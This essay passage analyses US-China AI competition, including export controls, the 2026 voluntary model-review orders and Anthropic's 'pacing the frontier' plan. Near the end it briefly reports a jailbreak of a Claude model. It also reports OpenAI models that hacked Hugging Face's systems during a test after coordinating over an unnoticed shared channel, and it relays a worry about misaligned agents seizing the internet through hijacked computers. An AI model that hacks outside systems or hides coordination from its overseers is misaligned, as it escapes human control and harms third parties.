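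Finally, a leader may use its lead to get further ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums it up as "win first, tidy up later". A government tolerates some danger now to build a lasting lead, and plans to impose rules afterwards from a position of strength. The case for a wide lead sounds similar, since there too safety is supposed to follow once the leader is far enough ahead. But a government that never decides how large a lead is enough can always find a reason to continue, as OpenBrain's leaders do in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

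### From a lead of years to a lead of months

The estimate that the US led China by three years or more is loose. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, attributes it to some experts in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and the US first restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The lead may have been shorter by October 30, 2023, when President Biden issued an executive order that made AI companies report basic safety information to the government. Two days later, at a summit in Britain, the US and China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. According to Abiri, its only firm commitment was to meet again.

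The Biden administration had a long lead, but it neither put off safety rules nor relaxed about staying ahead. Turkel's *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race* describes how it tightened chip controls in the same month as its executive order on AI. But its safety measures were light, and people were already citing China as a reason not to adopt stricter ones. Abiri cites a 2023 Senate hearing at which the tech industry's leading trade group warned that too much regulation would give authoritarian countries an advantage. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told senators that year that an American pause would hand power to adversaries.

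China was loosening its own rules at the time, although it was far behind. In July 2023 its regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance. They kept strict content controls and mandatory security assessments, so the change was narrower than American deregulation would be.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, released a little over four months earlier. Arbel and Tokson think o1's release helped OpenAI's competitors, even though OpenAI said little about its methods, because it proved that the approach worked and so showed them where to direct their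 efforts.

Trump called DeepSeek's system a "wake-up call" and said the US had to be "laser-focused" on winning. His administration's policies look like racing. Within days of the repeal, he ordered officials to change policies that might hold back AI development and made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's dominance. Vice President JD Vance warned that if the US paused to work on safety, Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-run AI. In July the White House called for less regulation in its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race".

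R1 probably did not cause the repeal, because a new president prepares first-day orders before taking office. R1 could have influenced the Action Plan six months later, but by then the administration had already chosen its direction. Congress also rejected part of the program, a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, even though the ban's supporters argued in advertisements that China must not get the upper hand.

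### Mythos and the order Trump first refused to sign

By the spring of 2026, the US lead looked wider than it had after DeepSeek released R1. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's best model was about eight months behind. In May, Amodei said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

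In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because of its hacking skills. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the company shared the model with 20 trusted organizations, later expanded to 150, so they could strengthen critical infrastructure. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the White House then stopped Anthropic from adding more companies. Anthropic was giving up some of the commercial value of its lead, and the government had begun, without any law or published rule, to decide who could use a model.

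Officials disagreed about what should replace this improvised arrangement. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that companies might have to wait until models were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The White House retreated from the idea within 48 hours of floating it, according to Bailey's *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game* (2026).

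The draft order was much milder. Companies could choose to give national security agencies access to a new model up to 90 days before its release, leaving time to find and patch software flaws that the model could exploit. The National Security Agency would run classified tests to decide which models were powerful enough to qualify. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) note in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the draft expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. They accept that participating companies would release their models later than others, but consider the gain in security worth the delay.

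On May 21, Trump called off the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (PBS News, *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order*, 2026). He also called the lead "very substantial" (Mitchell, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*, 2026). Trump believed the US was far ahead, and he treated the lead as something to protect rather than as an opportunity to work on safety. This fits the third kind of complacency, using the lead to pursue dominance, much better than it fits putting safety off because there is time.

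Even a full 90-day review would have delayed only the release of a finished model, so it could have narrowed the gap between released US and Chinese models without reducing the actual US lead.

Trump signed a revised order on June 2, twelve days after he refused the first. The review was still voluntary, but its maximum length had fallen from 90 days to 30. According to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026), reports on the earlier draft described a process to "vet" models for national security risks, but the signed order gives the government early access to models without saying that it will evaluate them.

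The government's toughest measure of the period followed almost at once. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, new models with added safeguards. Three days later the government barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic took both offline, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Amazon had told officials about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to TheZvi's *AI #173*, the method was to ask Fable to fix some code, which led it to find security flaws that two less capable models also found easily. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a Commerce Department review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

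Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned on May 26 that, without a settled process, the White House would respond to an AI scare with whatever it could put together under pressure. The June order called for such a process, but officials had not yet designed it when they acted against Fable 5.

### The lead narrows again

On July 16, ten weeks after Amodei's estimate, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Chow wrote that the US lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". In more careful measurements that month, Chinese models were a month and a half to about six months behind.

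David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's AI adviser until March, called the news about Kimi K3 "concerning" and used it to argue against regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). In May, when the lead looked wide, he had phoned Trump to argue against the voluntary review. Trump's reasoning also changed little, and in September he was still playing down the need for checks on AI and saying he didn't want to give up the US edge, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

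Trump did not withdraw the June order that summer, even though the lead looked narrow, which suggests that a narrow lead does not make racing irresistible. Officials finished the framework for voluntary testing in August. But they had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Chow lists the questions that Washington was asking after Kimi K3: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. The list does not include whether to slow down.

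### Presidents, lobbyists and scares

The government adopted its only general reporting requirement when the lead looked widest, and repealed it when the lead looked much narrower. This pattern in the table fits the view that a wide lead makes a slowdown easier, but the presidency also changed hands between those two dates, and Biden and Trump disagreed about regulation in general. One source quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein explained the canceled signing by saying that Trump "just hates regulation".

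The last three rows all fall within Trump's second term, so they allow a fairer comparison. His administration did the most about AI safety in the spring of 2026, when the lead looked wider than it had in 2025 or would in July. This also seems to support the view that a wide lead makes a slowdown easier. However, Mythos Preview both widened the US lead in hacking skills and frightened officials, so the effect of the lead can't be separated from the effect of the fear. The action against Fable 5 is easier to interpret, because officials cited a security flaw and the gap with China played no apparent part.

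Trump's two decisions on the voluntary review are the most informative comparison because they were only twelve days apart, too little time for the US lead to have changed much. He rejected one version on May 21 and signed another on June 2. The second version had weaker terms, and he was under pressure from both sides.

Kahn reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop AI, called Trump to oppose the first draft, as Sacks did. Sacks feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing system in practice and that a later president could make it compulsory. But Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. Inside the White House, a group that reportedly included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the order signed. More than 60 of Trump's political allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had asked him to go further and make testing mandatory.

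Republican voters also seemed to want more oversight. In a Future of Life Institute poll, 79 percent of them favored government testing of models before release, and 87 percent thought the government should be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute advocates for AI safety, so its poll may overstate support, but the margins are large.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives another reason to doubt that the size of the lead decides these arguments. Some people, including Sacks, oppose safety rules for fear of losing to China but have also supported looser limits on chip sales to China, which Alexander thinks would shrink the lead far more than safety rules would. They reply that the sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Alexander finds this naive because China has long tried to make its own version of whatever it buys.

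### Whether talk of a race defeats safeguards at any gap

Abiri and "The AI Race Isn't Real" attribute the harm to the idea of a race, whatever the size of the lead. If they are right, widening or narrowing the gap will not make a slowdown much easier, because opponents can argue that a wide lead must be protected or that a narrow one leaves no time to lose.

Abiri argues that sacrificing regulation makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows companies down considerably, and being ahead without safeguards makes the country safer. He rejects all three premises. To show that a lead is unlikely to last, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. To show that regulation need not slow companies down much, he cites a pilot program for the US government's voluntary framework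 on managing AI risks, in which 67 percent of participants said it had streamlined their work. He also argues that deregulation exposes every country, including the leader, to AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons.

His evidence on the burden of regulation is the weakest. Companies that take part in a voluntary program may well find it useful, but their answers are weak evidence about rules strict enough to slow the training of a new model. His evidence on lasting leads is stronger, and it complicates both sides of the debate about slowing down. If rivals erase a lead within about a year anyway, the lead is too short to allow a long slowdown. But a leader that will soon lose its lead also gives up less by using it to put safety first.

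Arbel and Tokson add that an AI race has no finish line. The space race ended with a landing on the Moon, whereas countries will keep improving their AI indefinitely, and a country could win for good only by permanently disabling its rival. They also think that talk of a race helps to create one. Each side sees the other's investment as a threat and responds with more of its own, and companies that want to neglect safety get an excuse. They want the government to weigh the benefits of a lead against the dangers, as it does when it regulates medicines or cars.

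They acknowledge that some technological leads last. A few countries have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, which require enormous investment and manufacturing skills that are hard to copy. AI methods spread more easily, through published papers, staff who change jobs and distillation. They also accept that recursive self-improvement might give the leader a lasting advantage, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit it. Coming first could matter as much as the people they criticize believe if self-improvement does not level off, which is the main focus of the race models and *AI 2027*.

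The four moments support part of their argument. People warned about losing to China in 2023, when the lead looked wide, and still did in July 2026, when it looked very narrow. But the warnings did not always succeed. Biden issued his order, Congress rejected the ban on state rules, and Trump eventually signed the voluntary review. Talk of a race seems to have kept safeguards weak more often than it prevented them.

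### What safety rules cost

Alexander accepts the idea of a race and estimates how much ground the US would lose by adopting safety rules. He considers proposals such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, under which the largest companies would publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. He guesses that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already test AI models, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. If a company paid $25 million for similar work and spent at least $25 billion to train its next model, the tests would add no more than 0.1 percent to the cost. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would raise this to about 1 percent. Outside audits and chips that report their location might add another 1 percent.

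If ten times the compute is worth one to two years, as he estimates, and time scales with the logarithm of compute, a 2 percent increase in cost sets a company back by

log₁₀(1.02) × (12 to 24 months) ≈ 0.1 to 0.2 months,

or about three to six days. Alexander also considers a case in which he is wrong by a factor of ten and there are ten such rules, each adding 10 percent. Training would then cost twice as much, and the same formula gives a delay of about four to seven months. That is roughly the whole US lead of late 2026, so the estimate is reassuring only while the rules stay close to those he describes.

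It also leaves out the time a finished model spends waiting for review. The 30 days in the June order are five to ten times as long as the delay from a 2 percent cost, though they affect a model's release, not its development.

Some safety rules might even help the US stay ahead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and better protection would also keep out Chinese spies. Alexander adds that modest rules could prevent a small disaster that might frighten the government into imposing much harsher rules. The action against Fable 5 is a mild example of how quickly a government can act after a scare.

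If Alexander is roughly right, the US could have adopted these rules at any point since 2023 without losing its lead, so the width of that lead was a poor reason to reject them. A six-month slowdown would be at least thirty times as long as the delay he estimates from the rules, and he does not argue that the US could slow down that much alone and stay ahead. He points out that most people who want a pause want China to pause as well.

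## Export controls as a way to buy time

While American officials argued over safety rules at home, they were also trying to hold China back. Since October 2022 the US has used export controls to keep Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips and many of the machines that make them. Some people support the controls simply because they want the US to be far ahead. Others also see them as a way to make caution affordable. Their argument has four steps:

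1. Controls limit how much compute Chinese companies can use.
2. With less compute, Chinese companies fall further behind.
3. American developers and officials then feel less pressure to hurry.
4. They put the extra time into safety.

The evidence is strongest for the first step and weakest for the last.

### Two versions of the argument

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. If the US closes the gaps in its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models, US AI could be 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, with the lead still growing. If it doesn't, Chinese models may be only a few months behind. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models sooner and with less safety testing, and that governments might avoid regulating them for fear of falling behind. Anthropic would gain commercially from tighter controls,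 because Chinese companies compete with it for customers.

*Preparing for AI Research Automation* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, considers what could happen if AI systems took over most AI research and large jumps in ability began to arrive every week or even every day. IFP wants to extend the US lead to give the country more time to prepare. It thinks a longer lead would also make precautions easier to justify. American companies could then move some of their compute from automated research to alignment and security.

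### From chips to months

China makes few advanced chips. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei, the leading Chinese chip company, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. IFP puts the US advantage in production at 50 to 100 times. But Chinese companies also use many foreign chips, so IFP estimates that the US has only about ten times as much computing power available as China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the figure at nine times.

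IFP links the tenfold advantage to a US lead of about eight months, slightly longer than most measurements from late 2026. It expects an advantage of well over a hundredfold to add several months. Stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models might add another seven months, according to an industry estimate that IFP quotes. The table assumes that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same eight months to the lead.

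| US advantage in compute | Lead if distillation continues | Lead if distillation stops |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times (now) | 8 months | 15 months |
| 15 times (China has no smuggled chips) | 9 months | 16 months |
| 100 times (much tighter controls) | 16 months | 23 months |

IFP's best case is a lead of more than two years, which roughly matches the bottom right of the table. The middle row uses a figure from *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), a former National Security Council official's testimony to a Senate committee. The testimony cites an estimate that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. Ending all smuggling would therefore add only about a month and a half to the lead.

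Anthropic does not explain how it converts a compute advantage into a lead in months. It cites a study in which the US would have about eleven times China's compute if it tightened its restrictions. On IFP's scale, that advantage gives a lead of little more than eight months, so a lead of over a year would also require an end to distillation. On Alexander's scale, where ten times the compute gives a lead of one to two years, the same advantage produces almost exactly Anthropic's range. But the US already has nine or ten times China's compute, and its measured lead in late 2026 is only three to seven months. Either Alexander's scale overstates the lead that compute gives, or Chinese companies close much of the gap by copying.

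A lead also takes time to build. If Chinese models are five months behind American ones in December 2026, Chinese companies would have to progress at about 70 percent of the American pace for the gap to reach 12 months by the end of 2028, and at about 20 percent for it to reach 24 months. The low end of Anthropic's forecast looks achievable, but the high end would require Chinese progress almost to stop, or American progress to become several times faster while China's did not.

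### How Chinese companies get American chips

IFP lists four ways China gets advanced chips despite the controls. The US licenses some sales, smugglers bring in other chips, and Chinese companies rent chips in foreign data centers. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea may also be making chips for front companies that buy on China's behalf.

The licensed sales show that US policy can change direction. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and in July it allowed them again. On December 2, Anthropic's head of national security opposed sales of the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip. His statement to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The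 administration approved H200 sales in principle that month.

The Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), wrote the detailed rules. From January 15, 2026, it would judge applications case by case instead of refusing them by default, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Exporters had to certify that there were enough chips for American customers, and a third party in the US had to test the chips. Chinese buyers had to vet their customers and stop banned ones from using the chips remotely, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains.

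Feith testified that no H200s had reached China as of April. Chinese policy was part of the reason. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the Chinese government wanted its AI companies to buy Chinese chips, so it discouraged them from buying the H200, even though it was better than the domestic chips available to them. They take this as a sign that China is not racing as fast as it can. If they are right, China's pace is partly a choice, and some of the fear behind American racing is misplaced.

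Feith offers less comforting explanations. The Chinese government may have been holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, or its companies may already have had better chips from smugglers and foreign data centers. The second explanation gets support from a White House claim, reported by IFP, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on some of Nvidia's most advanced chips, which it rented in Thailand. A company with access to those chips would lose little by turning down the H200. If the US cuts off the rented chips, refusing H200s will become a sacrifice, and China's decision will be better evidence of how much speed it is willing to give up.

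For a time, Chinese companies could apparently buy Blackwells outright abroad. Feith traces this to May 2025, when the Trump administration stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule on chip exports without formally replacing it. Subsidiaries of Chinese companies in countries such as Malaysia then seem to have bought servers full of the chips. BIS announced on May 31, 2026, that these purchases needed a license. But its guidance let genuine data center operators keep using the chips they already had "until further notice", according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

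### The rule of November 19, 2026

Renting was harder to stop, because export law mainly covers the sale and movement of chips, and a rented chip never enters China. BIS addressed this with a rule that took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world now needs a license if they know the data center will provide "significant" compute to companies that have headquarters in China or whose ultimate parent is Chinese.

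Compute counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a rating based on how many operations a chip performs per second and the size of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rates about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among linked data centers, because the rule adds up the compute in all of them.

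Data centers that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. If they don't, they "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for operators that need more American chips, but weaker for those that already have enough. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. BIS is accepting comments until January 19 and could still change the details. The rule's effect will also depend on how readily BIS grants licenses.

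Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas compute could double the time between its major releases, from six months to a year or more, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Other companies may have the same problem, since Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asia.

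Less frequent releases would widen the measured gap even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind on Raschka's index when Moonshot released its weights. If Moonshot released a model that close every six months, and no other Chinese company did better in between, the gap would range from two to eight months and average five. With a year between releases, it would range from two to fourteen months, and the average of eight would still fall short of a wide lead.

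### Distillation as a way round the controls

A company short of chips can save compute by training its own model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its models and those of its American competitors. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic called for tighter export controls and said this copying was helping Chinese companies close the gap quickly.

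Recent delays at Z.ai suggest that distillation matters and that American companies can make it harder. Z.ai had planned a November release for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The company missed that date partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, a person familiar with the matter told The Business Times. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has only 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it perform as well as models about three or four times its size. If so, Chinese companies can use better methods of their own to make up for some of what they lose.

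The political scientist Jeffrey Ding objects to this part of Anthropic's case in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter. He points to an argument that the company's broad language about distillation could hurt American AI developers too. He also doubts that Anthropic, which paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, is the right company to complain about copying. The second point does not bear on how much Chinese companies gain from distillation.

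Chip controls and measures against distillation partly reinforce each other. IFP notes that a small model learns less from a large one than a model closer to the large one's size would, so a company without the compute to train large models gains less from distillation. But the two measures would have different effects if the US slowed down.

### What a slower follower is worth

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that what matters for a slowdown is how the gap would change once the US slowed. They separate the abilities that Chinese companies develop with their own chips, researchers and data from those they get from the US, through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other means. They single out distillation as a large influence that the US could realistically reduce.

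Distillation helps a follower approach the leader's level but is much less help in surpassing it. A follower with plenty of compute can keep advancing and overtake a leader that has stopped. Measures against distillation therefore mainly protect the lead the US has when a slowdown begins, while chip controls have more effect on how long the slowdown can last.

If export controls caused a chip shortage that halved China's pace, a US with a six-month lead could pause for twelve months instead of six before China caught up, even though the controls had not increased its initial lead. If the US slowed to half speed instead of pausing, it would keep its full lead. Moonshot's warning about its release schedule suggests a slowdown of roughly this size, but only for one company and only if it loses all its overseas compute.

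Parrack argues on similar grounds that the US has room to limit the pace of frontier development. He expects a compute advantage to become more valuable as AI does more of the research, because a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. He considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the US could not. If five American companies divided a nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have less than twice as much compute as a single Chinese project using all of China's.

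Better methods will also shrink any advantage in chips. IFP estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability may be falling by a factor of ten or more each year. At that rate, a system needing ten times the compute China has today would be within its reach in about a year, and one needing a hundred times as much in about two. This assumes that China discovers or copies the better methods as fast as the US does. Chip controls can delay China's access to a dangerous ability but cannot prevent it permanently.

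### Whether a wider lead relieves the pressure

Anthropic presents its claim about close races as a prediction and gives no example of an American company that cut its safety work because China was close behind. Its figures describe Chinese companies. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. With a common jailbreak, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are good reasons to care which country is ahead, and they match what the 2013 race model predicts of a follower, but they don't show that a narrow lead makes the leader careless.

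Ding is not convinced that a large US lead would be safer. He quotes a passage in which Armstrong and colleagues find that adding competitors can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. But that passage is about the number of teams. Their model supports Anthropic's position on the size of the lead, because a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions without being overtaken.

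Anthropic's argument is weaker for a company whose nearest rival is American, because export controls don't slow that rival. The controls would mainly help the government, which could regulate all the American companies together with less fear that China would overtake them. But a government may not take that opportunity, as Trump showed when he refused to sign the first order on voluntary reviews while he thought the US was far ahead.

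### Who would spend the lead

Anthropic doesn't say how much of a 12- to 24-month lead the US should give up for safety, when it should do so, or who would decide. In its favorable scenario, the lead provides "breathing room for democracies to set the rules and norms" for frontier AI. But American companies keep releasing much more powerful models, and their lead is still growing in 2028, which suggests that they are not giving it up for safety.

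IFP's plan is more specific. It would apply once automated AI research crossed a threshold of severe risk, and CAISI would work out the thresholds in advance with advice from companies and outside experts. The government would then encourage companies to move people and compute away from the riskiest research. Only some of these resources would go to safety work, while others would go to making existing AI more widely useful.

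IFP does not say how many months of the lead this should use up. It leaves the division of resources between capabilities and safety to the future guidelines and doesn't ask the government or the companies to commit to following them. It also says progress under such a plan could still be much faster than today. A slowdown would then mean avoiding a sudden acceleration, and this slowdown might use up little of the lead if China had not reached the same stage.

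Other supporters of export controls do not intend to slow down. Chhabra asked senators to help keep "as large of a lead as possible", a goal under which no lead is big enough to use for a slowdown. Feith told them that strict export controls are consistent with light regulation at home. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it mentioned national security and American technological leadership but not AI safety.

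Export controls can lengthen the US lead, but they don't make its government willing to accept a longer delay. They help a government that already wants to slow down but is afraid to. Congress could link the longer lead to a slowdown by passing tighter controls together with a rule on when companies must slow down, but neither Anthropic nor IFP proposes this.

### Whether the controls backfire

Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of increasingly strict controls. They suspect the controls contributed to this by forcing China to develop cheaper methods and its own supply of chips. On OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026. That figure measures popularity on one service,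 which depends on price as much as capability.

Supporters reply that the gap would have narrowed faster without the controls. Chhabra asked where the US would be if it had never imposed them. Nobody can observe that, but Chinese companies have behaved as if the controls hurt them. Their executives complain publicly about a chip shortage, and in March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people over a scheme to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The narrowing is also weak evidence against strict controls, because so many restricted chips reached Chinese companies.

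On self-sufficiency, Feith argues that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without comparable controls provoking it. Its drive to make its own chips also began years before 2022. The H200 episode partly supports him, since the Chinese government favored domestic chips even when better American ones were available. So far that drive has not closed the hardware gap. Feith told senators that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that they could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

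How much this objection matters depends on how soon AI becomes decisive. Ding notes that Amodei, writing in January 2025, expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that his company now says 2028. Ding's research found that earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to change economies and armies. If AI follows that pattern, China will have time to build its own chip industry, and the US will have given up a source of influence for a temporary gain. If the critical period comes within two or three years, a Chinese chip industry that matures in the 2030s will arrive too late to affect it. One reader of the newsletter objected that Ding hardly considers the possibility of very rapid progress. By December, tilmanr and Schaeffer were citing new evidence that the critical period might come sooner than people had thought.

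Controls could also outlast the reason for them. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them partly to researchers who wanted to limit access to compute so that nobody could misuse advanced AI. In 2021 and 2022, the essay says, that general concern became a policy aimed at one country. It quotes Amodei, who warned in 2017 that a race between the US and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes" and in 2025 was one of the leading advocates of winning that race.

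Neither Anthropic nor IFP names a condition under which the US would lift the controls. Both support putting more of them into law, which would make them harder for a president to weaken but also harder to trade away. The Trump administration has loosened controls on two chips, first the H20 and then the H200. Its conditions for H200 sales covered American supply, testing of the chips and who could use them, but none required buyers to do anything about the safety of the AI they would build.

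## The 2026 proposal to pace the frontier and Anthropic's training delay

In the second half of 2026, while the US government was tightening its chip rules, OpenAI and Anthropic began to delay parts of their work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also published a plan for slowing the whole industry, which he calls "pacing the frontier". The plan is to limit how fast the most capable AI systems improve without stopping their development.

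### From the July letter to the September essay

In July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", a number that later passed 1,300. They asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Such a mechanism is easier to support than an immediate slowdown. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours.

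That summer, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the models had been able to use what amounted to a shared message board for months of training, and OpenAI noticed this only after the break-in. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had "critical" hacking abilities (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)).

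OpenAI then stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security rules. Monitoring alone added about 20 percent to the compute needed to run the monitored models. At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed its own pause, which had lasted several weeks.

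By September 11, the day before Amodei published the essay setting out his plan, Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Altman soon backed pacing in public. He thought its drawbacks were worth accepting to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

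### Three steps, from one company to the world

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
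2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Without the evaluators, no company could tell whether a rival had kept a promise to slow down.

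The plan is a large change from what Amodei wrote in January 2026, when he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop.

He gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. The Hugging Face break-in also showed him what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

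Both reasons are about danger, not the size of the US lead. His estimate of the lead seems to have changed little during the year. In May he put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and in November he wrote that American companies were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. In the terms used for Greenblatt's plans, the delay a leader will accept (W) rose while its lead (L) stayed about the same.

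In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also thinks a slowdown would have been of little use in 2023, when people first proposed one. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Greenblatt and Larsen give a similar reason for pausing late.

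### Where an extra year would come from

Amodei believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment. He adds that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the US lead.

If the US slows down and China does not, each month the US gains uses up a month of its lead. The US can therefore gain at most the length of its lead, which is twelve months at the top of Amodei's range, and gaining that much would leave it with no lead. The same would be true of the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thought possible by 2028.

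Suppose the US is six months ahead and slows to half speed. The table uses the earlier formula to show how much time the US would gain before China caught up.

| China's pace (1 is normal) | Months until the lead is gone | Months gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 24 | 12 |
| 0.625 | 48 | 24 |
| 0.5 | Never | No limit |

The US would need China to slow by a quarter to gain one year, and by three-eighths to gain two. It would keep its whole lead only if China slowed as much as the US did. The promised extra year or two therefore depends on the third step, or on slowing China in some other way. This helps explain why Amodei wants to maintain export controls while the US seeks Chinese cooperation on safety.

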